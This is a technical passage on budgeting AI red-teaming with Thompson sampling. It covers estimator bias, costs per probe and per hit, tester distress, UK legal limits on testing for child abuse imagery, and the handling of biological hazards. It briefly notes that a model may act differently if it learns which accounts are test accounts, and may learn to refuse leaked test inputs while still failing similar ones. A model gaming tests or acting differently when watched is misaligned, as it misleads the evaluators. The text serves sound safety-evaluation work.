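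Another version, from *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2023), discounts the results but not the prior. It raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering. With a power of 1/γ and a uniform prior, the posterior after h hits and m misses is Beta(1 + h/γ, 1 + m/γ). For B that is Beta(1.25, 25.25), with a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.036, so B would win all three comparisons more often. But much of the increase comes from the uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and now carries more weight relative to the results. In D, 300 clean probes would give a mean of 0.013, 26 times the true rate, so a team that tempers this way needs a realistic prior first.

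Correlated probes are the clearest reason to choose a particular γ. If 300 probes from 12 templates carry as much information as 88 independent ones, the ordinary posterior is too narrow, and a γ of about 3.4 (300/88) corrects it. The right γ can differ between categories. Cost may be a reason to explore some categories less, but γ is a poor tool for that because its effect depends on whether the category's current estimate is above or below the others.

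### What the regret theory covers

Ordinary Thompson sampling with separate Beta posteriors already reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, so minimising regret is no reason to widen them. Jaiswal, Pati and Bhattacharya show that tempering still keeps regret logarithmic for any fixed power between 0 and 1, though the multiplier depends on the power.

Over shorter runs, narrowing the posterior often works better. In Chapelle and Li's simulations, constants of 0.5 and 0.25 tended to lower average regret before the long-run behaviour set in, but regret was very large in some runs. In their advertising test, halving the standard deviations reduced regret slightly, from 3.81% to 3.72%, while quartering them raised it to 4.45%.

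Min, Moallemi and Russo (2020), in *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies*, used a method they call posterior reshaping, which gave each arm its own four numerical settings. These controlled the centre and width of the draws, and how quickly the width shrank as the end of the budget approached. The researchers tuned the settings by simulating thousands of campaigns and adjusting them to increase the average reward.

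| Simulated problem | Regret, ordinary Thompson sampling | Regret, best tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 500 rounds | 59.0 | 45.1 |
| 5 arms with very different noise, 50 rounds | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| 20 arms, 20 rounds | 28.8 | 20.3 |

These simulations used normally distributed rewards, and the tuning relied on a simulator that matched the test problems. A red team would have to build such a simulator from past campaigns. In the last row, ordinary Thompson sampling tried each of the 20 arms about once. The tuned version improved on this by ignoring some arms, and which ones it ignored depended on chance during training. A red team that did the same with behaviour categories would leave some of them untested.

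Some theorems do call for a wider posterior, but for more complicated models of reward. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, studied arms whose posteriors have no simple formula, so that the algorithm has to sample from them approximately. If the best arm has an unlucky start, its draws must vary enough for it to recover. To guarantee this, they raise each arm's posterior density to the power

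1/(8dκ³),

where d is the number of unknown parameters for that arm and κ, which is at least 1, measures how awkward its distributions are. (This κ is not the strength of a prior.) The power is therefore at most 1/8, so even the simplest arm needs a great deal of widening. This is a true arm-by-arm adjustment, but it depends on the mathematical form of the rewards and not on severity or cost. The proof also assumes continuous rewards, which excludes hits and misses.

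*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where options share features, so a result for one option changes the estimates for others. With d features, tempering by a power of about 1/d keeps the regret bound at order d^(3/2) × √T × ln T. Without tempering, the paper's bound would grow exponentially with d. This could matter to a team that predicts hits from features of each probe, but it doesn't show how to set γ when each category has its own posterior.

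### Why adaptive results distort reported rates

A team may want to use the same probes to find failures and to support a published hit rate. But Thompson sampling makes the number of probes in a category depend on their results, and the usual methods for estimating a hit rate assume that the two are unrelated.

Suppose a team sends ten probes to A, whose true hit rate is 0.10. If all ten miss, the team stops probing A. Otherwise it sends 90 more. About 35% of such campaigns stop with an estimate of zero, and the others have an average estimate of 0.105. The average over all campaigns is 0.069, well below the true rate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard bandit rules bias estimates downward in this way. They send fewer probes after an unlucky start, so a low estimate tends to stay uncorrected, while further probes pull a high one back towards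 the true rate.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that estimates can also tend to be too high, when the team stops probing, or chooses which arm to report, because the results look good. If the team probes A until the first hit and then reports one divided by the number of probes, the average reported rate is 0.26.

Confidence intervals can fail too, especially when two arms tie for best. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) simulated two arms with equal mean rewards for 10,000 rounds. Over 10,000 runs, each arm's share of the rounds was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so an arm could get nearly all the rounds in one run and almost none in the next. Intervals calculated in the usual way contained the true mean less often than they should have. When the means were clearly different, the split was predictable,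 and the worse arm got about 18 rounds.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain how this happens. Suppose rewards have a variance of 1, and the draws are normal and centred on each arm's average so far. If two arms have averages m₁ and m₂ after n₁ and n₂ probes, the chance of choosing arm 1 next is

Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(σ/n₁ + σ/n₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is a factor that multiplies the variance of the draws. Ordinary Thompson sampling has σ = 1. If arm 1 is ahead by one standard error through luck alone, the rule chooses it 84% of the time. More data does not remove the problem, because a lead of one standard error is about as likely after a million probes as after a hundred. The same luck that distorts the averages therefore keeps steering the probes.

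With σ = 10, the same lead gives arm 1 only a 62% chance. If σ grows slowly with the total number of rounds, T, luck matters less and arms that tie for best end up with equal shares. Each arm's count then becomes predictable, and the ordinary interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) regains its 95% coverage in long runs. Halder and colleagues proved this for at most two tied arms, and Yan and Zhong proved it for any number. Yan and Zhong also proved it for a rule that keeps the variance unchanged and adds a bonus to each draw, with larger bonuses for arms that have had fewer probes.

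Yan and Zhong suggest σ = (1 + ln ln T)², which is about 10 for 10,000 probes. In simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, this brought the coverage of 95% intervals close to 95%, while coverage under ordinary Thompson sampling stayed clearly below that. But according to their long-run formula, a clearly worse arm gets about 7.5 times as many probes at σ = 10 as at σ = 1.

A red team can't rely on these theorems in every category. They assume normal draws and the same kind of noise in every arm, but the variance of a hit-or-miss result depends on the hit rate. They also use one factor for all arms, so they don't justify intervals from a campaign that sets γ separately for each category. The intervals are also unreliable when there are few hits. If the red team finds no hits in D, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, which would amount to certainty that the model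 is safe.

Bayesian intervals do not solve this problem. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) shows that in some adaptive settings, the share of repeated campaigns in which a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value is not 95%, even when there is so much data that the prior no longer matters. The posterior is still a correct statement of what the team should believe given its prior, however the team chose the probes.

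### Guaranteeing a minimum

A more direct control is to guarantee each category a minimum number of probes, whatever values Thompson sampling draws. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) guarantee each arm (here, a category) a fixed minimum share of the rounds throughout the campaign. Whenever an arm falls too far behind its share, the algorithm picks it next. Otherwise, any bandit rule, including Thompson sampling, can choose the arm.

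With a minimum share of 5% for each of the four categories and 10,000 probes, B, C and D get at least 500 each. If only raw hits count, using those 1,500 probes outside A loses about 137 of a possible 1,000 hits. This loss grows in proportion to the budget, while the loss from a fixed minimum number of probes stays the same however long the campaign runs. The 500 probes in D will probably find nothing, but if they all miss, the team can report an upper bound of about 0.6% on D's hit rate.

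A minimum also gives the team data for a published rate, provided that it fixes the number and type of these probes in advance and calculates the rate from them alone. The results can still update the posteriors, but pooling them with the adaptive results to calculate the rate brings the bias back. In *A burn-in(g) question*, Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026) studied two-treatment clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes that began with equal allocation and then became adaptive. Commonly used tests on the full data still produced too many false positives, even when the equal stage took up more than half of the trial. They recommend exact tests, which calculate error rates from the allocation rule itself.

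### Which control suits which category

D needs a minimum allocation. When the sampler counts raw hits, it neglects D because D's hit rate is low, and no reasonable γ makes up for that. With severity weights, the risk is instead that D takes the whole budget, and a sceptical prior works better against that than a wider posterior. If D starts at Beta(1, 1999), which has a mean of 0.0005, its first draw beats C's true value 61% of the time. After 1,000 probes without a hit, that falls to 47%, compared with 78% if D had started from a uniform prior.

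An optimistic prior suits a category that is new to the list because it attracts early probes and its influence fades as results come in. However, any strong prior may be wrong. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed a special case in which the prior gives probability p to the true set of reward rates. For poor priors, worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(T/p), so a prior that gives the truth a 1% chance can multiply the usual √T by ten. For good priors, it is proportional to √((1 − p)T), which at p = 0.99 is a tenth of √T. A team that is unsure of its prior for a severe category can also set a minimum amount of probing, which still produces evidence if the prior is too low.

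A wider posterior suits a category like B when its probes are similar to one another and it trails competing categories. Unlike a prior, γ keeps discounting results throughout the campaign, so the team should return γ to 1 once it has a more varied set of probes. A needs no extra exploration because it has a long record and low severity. If the team wants to publish A's rate, 300 probes set aside in advance would measure it to within about 3.4 percentage points.

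## What a probe costs in each category

In the invented example, a probe costs 1 unit in A (false reassurance) or B (leaked personal data), 2 in C (encouragement of self-harm) and 10 in D (hazardous biological help). Each figure combines very different things. Computing has a market price, but the harm to someone who reads encouragement of self-harm all day does not. In some categories, a successful probe can also be a crime.

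### The cost of a probe and the cost of a hit

Some costs arise even if the model behaves perfectly, such as computing and the time it takes to write a probe and judge the output. Others arise only after a hit, when someone has to confirm the harmful output, record it, and store it securely or destroy it. If f is the cost of every probe and h is the extra cost of a hit, the expected cost of a probe is

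f + θh.

Here f is a cost, not a judge's false-alarm rate. Dividing the expected cost of a probe, f + θh, by θ gives the expected cost of finding and handling one hit, f/θ + h. The split between f and h below is invented, but it adds up to the costs in the original example.

| Category | Hit rate θ | f | h | Expected cost per probe | Expected cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
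| B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 0.005 | 1.60 | 80 | 2 | 400 |
| D | 0.0005 | 9.50 | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 |

Handling a hit in D costs 1,000 units, but finding it costs 19,000. The average is also a poor guide to what a short campaign in D will cost. A team that sends 250 probes will most likely get no hits and spend 2,375 units, but with one hit it will spend 3,375. If it set aside only the average, 2,500 units, a hit would leave it 875 short, so it needs a reserve.

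Probes that find hits more often cost more on average, because each hit has to be handled. If an expert gets a hit in D once in 40 attempts, with f unchanged, the expected cost of a probe rises from 10 units to 34.5, although the cost per hit falls from 20,000 to 1,380. Handling rises from 5% of the cost of a probe to 72%. Importance sampling has the same effect. In the earlier example, 500 samples from the proposal model contained about 100 harmful outputs. Handling them at 1,000 units each would cost ten times the whole budget, so the method fits the budget in D only if a program judges the outputs and nobody has to read most of them.

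The team doesn't know θ, so it also has to estimate the expected cost. With a uniform prior and 300 clean probes in D, the posterior mean is 1/302, and a probe appears to cost about 12.8 units instead of 10. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and an expert charges 50 units to check each flag, false alarms add about 0.5 units per probe, as much as the real hits do. They belong in f because they arise without a hit.

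The team pays some costs only once per category, such as those for legal advice, staff vetting or a separate secure computer. A set-up cost of 1,000 units adds an average of 4 units per probe if the team runs 250 probes, but only 0.4 if it runs 2,500. The team has to decide before testing starts whether to pay the set-up cost. Once it has paid, the next probe costs only f + θh.

As of December 2026, no known study measures these costs by category, so the following table is a judgement about which costs are likely to dominate.

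| Category | Main cost of every probe | Main extra cost of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | Computing and judging | Recording the example |
| Leaked personal data | Setting up realistic invented records | Protecting the person, if the data is real |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Time spent playing a vulnerable or malicious user | Distress to whoever reads the output |
| Hazardous biological help | Specialists' time | Restricted review and secure storage |
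| Sexual images of children | Legal authorisation and supervision | Possible criminal liability, and distress |
| Misuse of tools by an agent | Building mock systems | Undoing the damage, if the tools are real |

### Harm to testers

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls red-teaming "interactional labor" because testers play malicious users, imagine the harm that might follow, document the output and then start again. A tester who spends an hour writing as an abuser bears some of the emotional burden even if the model refuses every request. That burden belongs in f, while the distress of reading and documenting a harmful answer belongs in h.

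The direct evidence about red-teamers comes mainly from interviews and press accounts. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to threats. In one interview study, people felt worse about themselves as they got better at red-teaming.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from other occupations. In a survey of 188 content moderators, those who more often saw distressing material had higher levels of lasting distress. Actors who played patients for medical trainees developed symptoms like those they acted out. Perhaps the most relevant comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. The effect was weaker but still present when the learner communicated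 only by text.

These comparisons make harm to red-teamers plausible but do not show how common it is or how much a single hit adds. Moderators may see thousands of graphic images or videos a day, while a red-teamer testing a text model may see a few harmful answers. Moderators, however, do not have to invent the abuse themselves. Red-teamers' experiences also vary, and those Anthropic surveyed about their well-being in an early study felt positively about the work, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. A team therefore has no published figure to use for h in category C and would have to ask its own testers.

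The value of h will probably also change during a campaign. Journalists who handle violent images sometimes compare viewing them to radiation exposure, where the total dose matters. If that is right, a tester's fiftieth hit does more harm than the first. But moderators report becoming desensitised, so later hits may feel easier, though desensitisation may itself be a form of harm.

Using AI models to write and judge probes removes most of the role-play, but a larger share of what reviewers read is then harmful. In the earlier example of a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate, about a third of the flagged outputs in C were harmful, compared with one in 200 of all outputs. Someone who reads only the flagged outputs therefore sees the same number of harmful ones as someone who reads everything, but in much less time.

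Pendse et al. recommend that testers discuss the work with colleagues afterwards and that each tester have a variety of projects. Fifteen minutes of discussion for every hour of testing raises the cost of a tester's time by a quarter. Giving testers variety conflicts with Thompson sampling, which tends to concentrate probes in a few categories. The algorithm can still choose the category of each batch if a manager assigns the batches so that each tester's work varies.

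### When a hit is a crime

In the UK, it is illegal to create, possess or distribute sexual images of children, even if they are AI-generated (UK Government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, 2026). A tester who gets a model to produce such an image may therefore commit the offence the test was meant to prevent. The Home Office wrote in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this. The same problem applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent.

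A tester can face legal risk even when the model refuses a request, because English law also punishes attempts. Requesting a fake intimate image of an adult can be a separate offence. A team can reduce the risk in that category by using photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, but nobody can give such consent on behalf of a child.

Text models also carry this legal risk, because a model's answer could contain written advice about sexually abusing children, which it is an offence to possess. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened its plans for a testing defence to include advice on grooming.

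That defence is in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for specified offences. The testing can investigate either whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or whether the technology could be used to produce it. The second purpose would cover red-teaming a general-purpose model.

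The Secretary of State decides whom to authorise. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the internet. Government staff could also be authorised, according to the UK Government's memorandum. The regulations can attach conditions, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and impose fees to recover the government's costs. The UK Government promised a group of experts to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' well-being.

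Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the Secretary of State the power to create the defence. It doesn't protect testers until the Secretary of State has made regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and has authorised the testers. No such regulations had been found by December 2026, but they may exist, so a team would have to check before sending any probes.

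Even for an authorised team, the defence may not cover every offence. Section 112 lists the offences it can cover, and the Secretary of State can change the list. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), new offences took effect in England and Wales on 6 November, with sentences of up to three years for possessing prohibited images and five for publishing them. They concern pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation, simulated incest, or sexualised minors. In August, the list in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* included the strangulation offence but not the new offences on sex between relatives or on performers who are, or pretend to be, under 16. These offences depend partly on whether a reasonable person would think the people shown were real, so a realistic AI image could fall under them.

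The testing method can also create a legal risk. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a program for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. Importance sampling uses a proposal model adapted to produce the harmful behaviour more often, so building one for this category might itself be illegal. Section 112 includes this offence in the list, so an authorised tester could be protected.

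In the United States, federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and as of 2025 it had no comparable defence for AI testing. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might help a tester who gets an illegal image by accident, but it does not cover producing images, and a campaign designed to produce them would quickly exceed the limit.

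### Hazardous biological outputs

Possessing an AI model's answer about biology is less often a crime, although laws on terrorism and export control can apply. A correct answer is dangerous because it is useful to anyone who obtains it, so laboratories and public institutes limit who can see the questions, the answers, or both.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published its first test results in May 2024. It reported how well models answered more than 600 questions on biology and chemistry, but kept the questions private and did not name the models. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students. Within each group, it randomly assigned people to use the internet either alone or with GPT-4. The experts assigned GPT-4 had a version that would answer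 dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version.

Testers can also ask about knowledge that is related to the danger but less harmful in itself. Li, Pan and colleagues took this approach in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), and removed sensitive material before publishing their questions. This lowers h, but a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon. The method of Jones and colleagues, which calculates the probability of one chosen sentence, also avoids generating new hazardous text, though someone still has to write that sentence and keep it secure.

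Only a few specialists are allowed to see the outputs in D, so reviewers are scarce, and a team may have nobody available to judge more probes even when it has the money to run them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 10,000 probes in D produce about 105 flags, which take more than 52 hours to check at half an hour each.

The team also has to decide what to keep. Developers need evidence of the failure, and may reuse the input to test later versions. But whenever a later version fails the test, it produces the hazardous text again and the team incurs h again. One compromise is to keep the input and the verdict under restricted access, and destroy the output once a specialist has confirmed it and the developers have finished their repair. Without authorisation, keeping an illegal image even until the repair may be an offence.

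### Live systems and future training data

Testing the public version of a model can affect people outside the red team. An agent connected to real tools might delete a customer's file or send an email, and some of these actions cannot be undone. Mock files and mailboxes, like those in CART, prevent this. They replace a large, unpredictable h with the steady cost of building and maintaining the mock system, which must resemble the real one closely enough for the results to apply to it.

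Even harmless probes can disrupt a live service. The company's monitoring staff may investigate a tester's account as if it belonged to an attacker, which leaves them less time for real attacks. They may also have to read harmful outputs without having agreed to. The team can avoid much of this by telling the staff which accounts are used for testing, as long as the model doesn't also get this information, since it might then behave differently.

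Probes can also leak into training data if the developer trains new models on user conversations. A later model may then learn to refuse the exact inputs in the test while still failing on similar ones. The measured hit rate would fall by more than the true rate, and the team would have to write new probes. In D, that could mean losing months of specialists' work. A leaked harmful output could also teach a later model the behaviour. Benchmark designers often put a unique string in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training, but this works only if developers look for the string.

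### As computing gets cheaper

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. There is no reason to expect most exposure costs to fall that fast. Suppose computing and exposure each account for 5 of the 10 units in D, and exposure costs stay constant. After a year, computing would cost 0.38 units, and exposure would make up 93% of the 5.38-unit total. After two years, exposure's share would be above 99%.

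This probably overstates the change for many teams. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance, while a red team often has to test the newest model and pay its price. The saving applies more clearly to the models that write probes and judge outputs, because last year's level of performance may be good enough for those tasks.

Cheaper computing can increase the total harm to testers as well as its share of the cost. If a team responds by sending ten times as many probes in C, the hit rate stays the same, and people confirm every hit, they will have ten times as many harmful outputs to read.

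### Prices and prohibitions

A team can price computing, staff time, secure storage, discussion sessions and government fees. It can also add a rough allowance for distress, based on what testers report and how much recovery time they need. It can then include these costs when comparing categories.

If the law forbids an output, a team has to rule out the probes that could produce it before comparing any costs, because a very high h does not work as a prohibition. Suppose the team sets h at a million units for an illegal output, and the hit rate is one in a million. The expected cost rises by only one unit per probe, which may not discourage testing at all. After a million probes, there is a 63% chance that the team has produced at least one illegal output.

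Some probes are prohibited unless they are authorised. A UK team may not probe a model for sexual images of children without authorisation. If the team has it and keeps to its conditions, the work involves fees, supervision costs and strain on the testers. Similarly, an agent under test should have no access to real customers' accounts unless the customers have agreed.

Harm to testers needs to be counted in the cost of a probe, and it also needs a limit. Anyone who withdraws consent must be able to stop, however valuable the next hit would be. A team might also limit each reviewer to confirming ten hits a week in C. At a hit rate of 0.005, one reviewer could then support about 2,000 probes a week on average. If better probes raised the hit rate to 0.05, that would fall to 200.

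A category that the team is not allowed to probe should appear in its results as untested, because the absence of hits is not evidence about the model. Some indirect testing may still be possible. For example, after taking legal advice, a team could disconnect the image generator and measure how often the filter in front of it blocks prohibited requests. This would give a failure rate for the filter, but not for the generator.

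## Putting cost into the allocation rule

Once a team has priced its probes, the simplest way to use the prices in Thompson sampling is to divide each category's sampled reward by the price of a probe in that category. D (hazardous biological help) then needs ten times the sampled reward of A (false reassurance) to score as highly.

### Reward divided by cost

*Thompson Sampling for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2015) extended the rule to arms whose costs differ and are uncertain. Each arm has two Beta distributions, one for its average reward and one for its average cost. The algorithm repeats three steps until the budget runs out.

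1. Draw a reward and a cost for every arm from its two distributions.
2. Play the arm with the highest ratio of drawn reward to drawn cost.
3. Pay the actual cost, collect the actual reward, and update both of that arm's distributions.

Rewards and costs must lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm turns fractional values into 0 or 1 with a biased coin, as it would for graded verdicts.

A red team that knows its costs in advance can drop the second distribution. For a category with severity weight w and fixed cost c, it draws a hit rate θ and scores the category as wθ/c. Suppose the team in the invented example has finished the equal split and receives a second budget. It has found 250 hits in A, 50 in B (leaked personal data), 6 in C (encouragement of self-harm) and none in D. The table shows each category's chance of getting the next probe, with uniform priors for A, B and C.

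| Prior for D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | under 1% | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| Beta(1, 1999) | under 1% | 24% | 71% | 5% |

Dividing by cost does not make up for a carelessly chosen prior. With a uniform prior, D gets 70% of the next probes and about 93% of the money, although its true ratio is only 0.10. With the sceptical prior, most probes go to C, which has the highest true ratio, 0.25.

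Xia and colleagues prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget. For each inferior arm, the main term of their bound is slightly more than

2 ln(budget) × (r* + 1)² / (c × Δ),

where r* is the best arm's ratio, c is the inferior arm's expected cost and Δ is the gap between the two arms' ratios. To apply this to the example, the team has to divide rewards by 2,000 and costs by 10 so that they fit between 0 and 1. The most it could then expect to earn is 1.25, while the term for B alone is about 550,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful here.

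The simulations are more encouraging. With 10 and 100 arms, the rule had lower regret than four alternatives. One alternative spent the first tenth of its budget exploring and then committed to the arm that looked best. In one setting, it missed the best arm in 13 of 500 runs and lost an average of 4,630 in those runs, compared with 1,020 in the other runs.

Reward-to-cost ratios become unreliable when a cost is close to zero. *Budgeted Multi-Armed Bandits with Asymmetric Confidence Intervals* (Heyden, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One returns 0.8 for a cost of 0.2, and the other returns 0.1 for a cost of 0.1. After 1,000 plays of each, an earlier upper-confidence-bound rule scored them at about 3 and 49, because it allowed that the second arm might cost almost nothing. They also criticise the use of a biased coin in budgeted Thompson sampling, because it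 throws away the information that a cost hardly varies. Their rule had lower regret in their tests. A team with fixed, known costs avoids both problems.

### When a hit costs extra

The theorem of Xia and colleagues assumes that an arm's reward is independent of its cost. In red-teaming, a hit brings both the reward and the extra cost h of confirming and storing the output. Separate draws could combine a high hit rate with a low cost for handling hits, which is impossible. The team should use a single draw of θ for both, with the score

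wθ / (f + θh),

where f is the cost of every probe. The split between f and h matters a great deal if D's hit rate turns out to be higher than expected. Each column below gives D the same expected cost of 10 units at its original hit rate.

| Hit rate of D | Fixed cost of 10 | f = 9.5, h = 1,000 | f = 2, h = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
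| 0.05 | 10.00 | 1.68 | 0.125 |

In the last column, a tenfold rise in the hit rate increases the ratio only from 0.10 to 0.12, because each hit adds cost as well as value. The ratio can never exceed w/h, which is 0.125, so C would be a better use of money even if every probe in D were a hit.

Cayci, Eryilmaz and Srikant (2020), in *Budget-Constrained Bandits over General Cost and Reward Distributions*, allow costs and rewards to be correlated. They prove that always playing the arm with the highest ratio of expected reward to expected cost falls short of the best possible policy by at most a fixed amount, however large the budget. This supports the single-draw score as a target. They also prove that a learning rule can approach that target with logarithmic regret, but they assume that an arm's extra reward per unit of extra cost is no higher than its overall ratio. This assumption fails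 when only hits add cost, because the extra reward per unit of extra cost is then w/h, which is always higher than the overall ratio. No proof covering this case for Thompson sampling had been found by December 2026.

### Stopping after the first confirmed hits

A rule that treats D's cost as fixed sends more probes to D after a hit, even though hits cost the most there. After 300 clean probes with a uniform prior, D's draw exceeds C's true ratio 69% of the time. A single hit raises this to 94%.

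Suppose h is 16,000. The first hit then costs more than the example's whole budget, so the team needs a reserve before it starts. A second hit on the same failure would cost another 16,000 units and, at half weight, be worth 1,000 points. Spending the same money on C would earn about 4,000 points. The team should therefore pause D at the first flag and ask a specialist to confirm it. Probing can continue if the flag was a false alarm, but if it was a real hit, the developers should repair the model before anyone looks for more.

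The team should agree beforehand on how many more examples, if any, the developers need to test a repair. Stopping early can also leave a second, unrelated weakness undiscovered. The team can look for it after the repair, starting a new record for D because the old hit rate no longer applies.

Halving the value of repeats gives a similar rule for categories that take fewer units per hit. A hit in C takes 400 units on average to find and handle. The first hit on a particular failure is worth 100 points, or 0.25 points per unit. If the next hit is likely to repeat that failure, the ratio falls to about 0.125, and B, with a ratio of 0.20, becomes the better choice. If C still has many undiscovered failures, it remains the better choice.

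### How far to explore an expensive category

Exploring a category pays off only if its true hit rate exceeds the rate at which it would tie with the best category, which is

best ratio × c / w.

For D this break-even rate is 0.25 × 10 / 2,000, or 0.00125. Substituting it for θ* in the Lai–Robbins formula gives a rough minimum for exploration in a long campaign. The table shows how much that minimum rises with each tenfold increase in budget, with costs held constant.

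| Category | True hit rate | Break-even rate | Extra probes | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 32 | 32 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.025 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | 7,900 | 79,000 |

A needs little exploration because its hit rate is far below its break-even rate. Establishing that D is worse than C would take far more than the team's 10,000 units, so the team can only decide how many units to spend on the possibility that D is better.

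A higher cost reduces the need for exploration more than proportionally. If a probe in D cost 100 units, D's break-even rate would be 0.0125, and the number of extra probes would fall from 7,900 to about 220, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 80 takes far fewer probes than ruling out a rate of 1 in 800. Exploration should therefore increase with the chance that a category's hit rate exceeds its break-even rate. That chance depends on both uncertainty and cost. Widening the posterior is a poor substitute because it can lower the chance as well as raise it.

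Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, add a minimum ratio called an indifference point, which is what the money would earn if the team spent it elsewhere. If repairing known failures were worth 0.15 points per unit, probes in A and D would not be worth their cost at the true hit rates, even with money left over. In the paper's model, the player knows the costs and can play several arms per round within an average budget. The paper proves that a version of Thompson sampling has the lowest possible regret in the long run.

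Exploration is also less useful near the end of a budget, when the team has little money left to act on what it learns. Jeong and Min (2024), in *Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits*, point out that the ratio rule ignores this. For each category, their revised rule draws a hit rate, then simulates the results of nearly all the probes the remaining money would buy. It calculates the average hit rate the team would expect after seeing those results, and divides that by cost. When little money is left, there are too few simulated results to change the current average much, so the rule explores less.

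Suppose D starts at Beta(1, 1999) and the team knows C's ratio. The ordinary ratio rule chooses D about 8% of the time, no matter how much money remains. The revised rule chooses it 3.7% of the time with 10,000 units left and 0.06% with 500 left. In simulations, Jeong and Min's algorithms reduced regret by up to 75%.

Another approach is to seek only information that could change the choice. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) picks arms to minimise the squared expected regret divided by the information gained about which arm is best. No version that also accounts for exposure costs had been found by December 2026. The closest result is in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015), which shows that, for estimating unknown quantities, choosing the test with the most expected information per unit of expected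 cost is optimal in the long run.

That rule could mislead a red team. Suppose A's hit rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20, and D's is equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.005. A unit of cost yields about 250 times as much information in A as in D. But A would not be the best category at either of its possible hit rates, whereas D would be the best by a wide margin at 0.005 if its cost is fixed.

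Some teams may use their probes only to decide which single category to repair, so hits found along the way earn no reward. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies this kind of problem. When arms cost different amounts, finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. For equal costs, the paper gives an efficient method that achieves at least 43% of the best possible value. It also gives upper limits on what further testing could add, which a team could use to decide when to stop.

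### Separate budgets for costs that money cannot cover

A single ratio is appropriate only if the team can trade every resource against every other. The team cannot, for example, spend more money to let a tester exceed a weekly limit on distress. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives each resource its own budget and ends the campaign when any one runs out.

Separate budgets can make a mixture of arms better than any single arm. Suppose the team has 10,000 units of money, but its testers may confirm only 10 hits in C. These calculations use average results.

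| Plan | Points from B | Points from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only C until the limit | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probe only B | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Probe C to the limit, then B | 1,200 | 1,000 | 2,200 |

The ten hits in C take about 2,000 probes and 4,000 units, which leaves 6,000 units for B. Allowing one more hit would move 400 units from B to C and gain 20 points. Relaxing the limit is therefore worth 20 points per hit, which a manager can weigh against the strain on testers. One of the algorithms in *Bandits with Knapsacks* learns such values during the campaign by raising the value of resources that are running out faster.

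A team can learn little under a tight limit. With m arms and a smallest budget of b, the regret bound of Badanidiyuru and colleagues has a term equal to the best possible total multiplied by √(m/b). For four categories and a limit of 10 hits, this term is 63% of the best possible total, before constants and logarithms. A team with such a small limit should rely more on past results.

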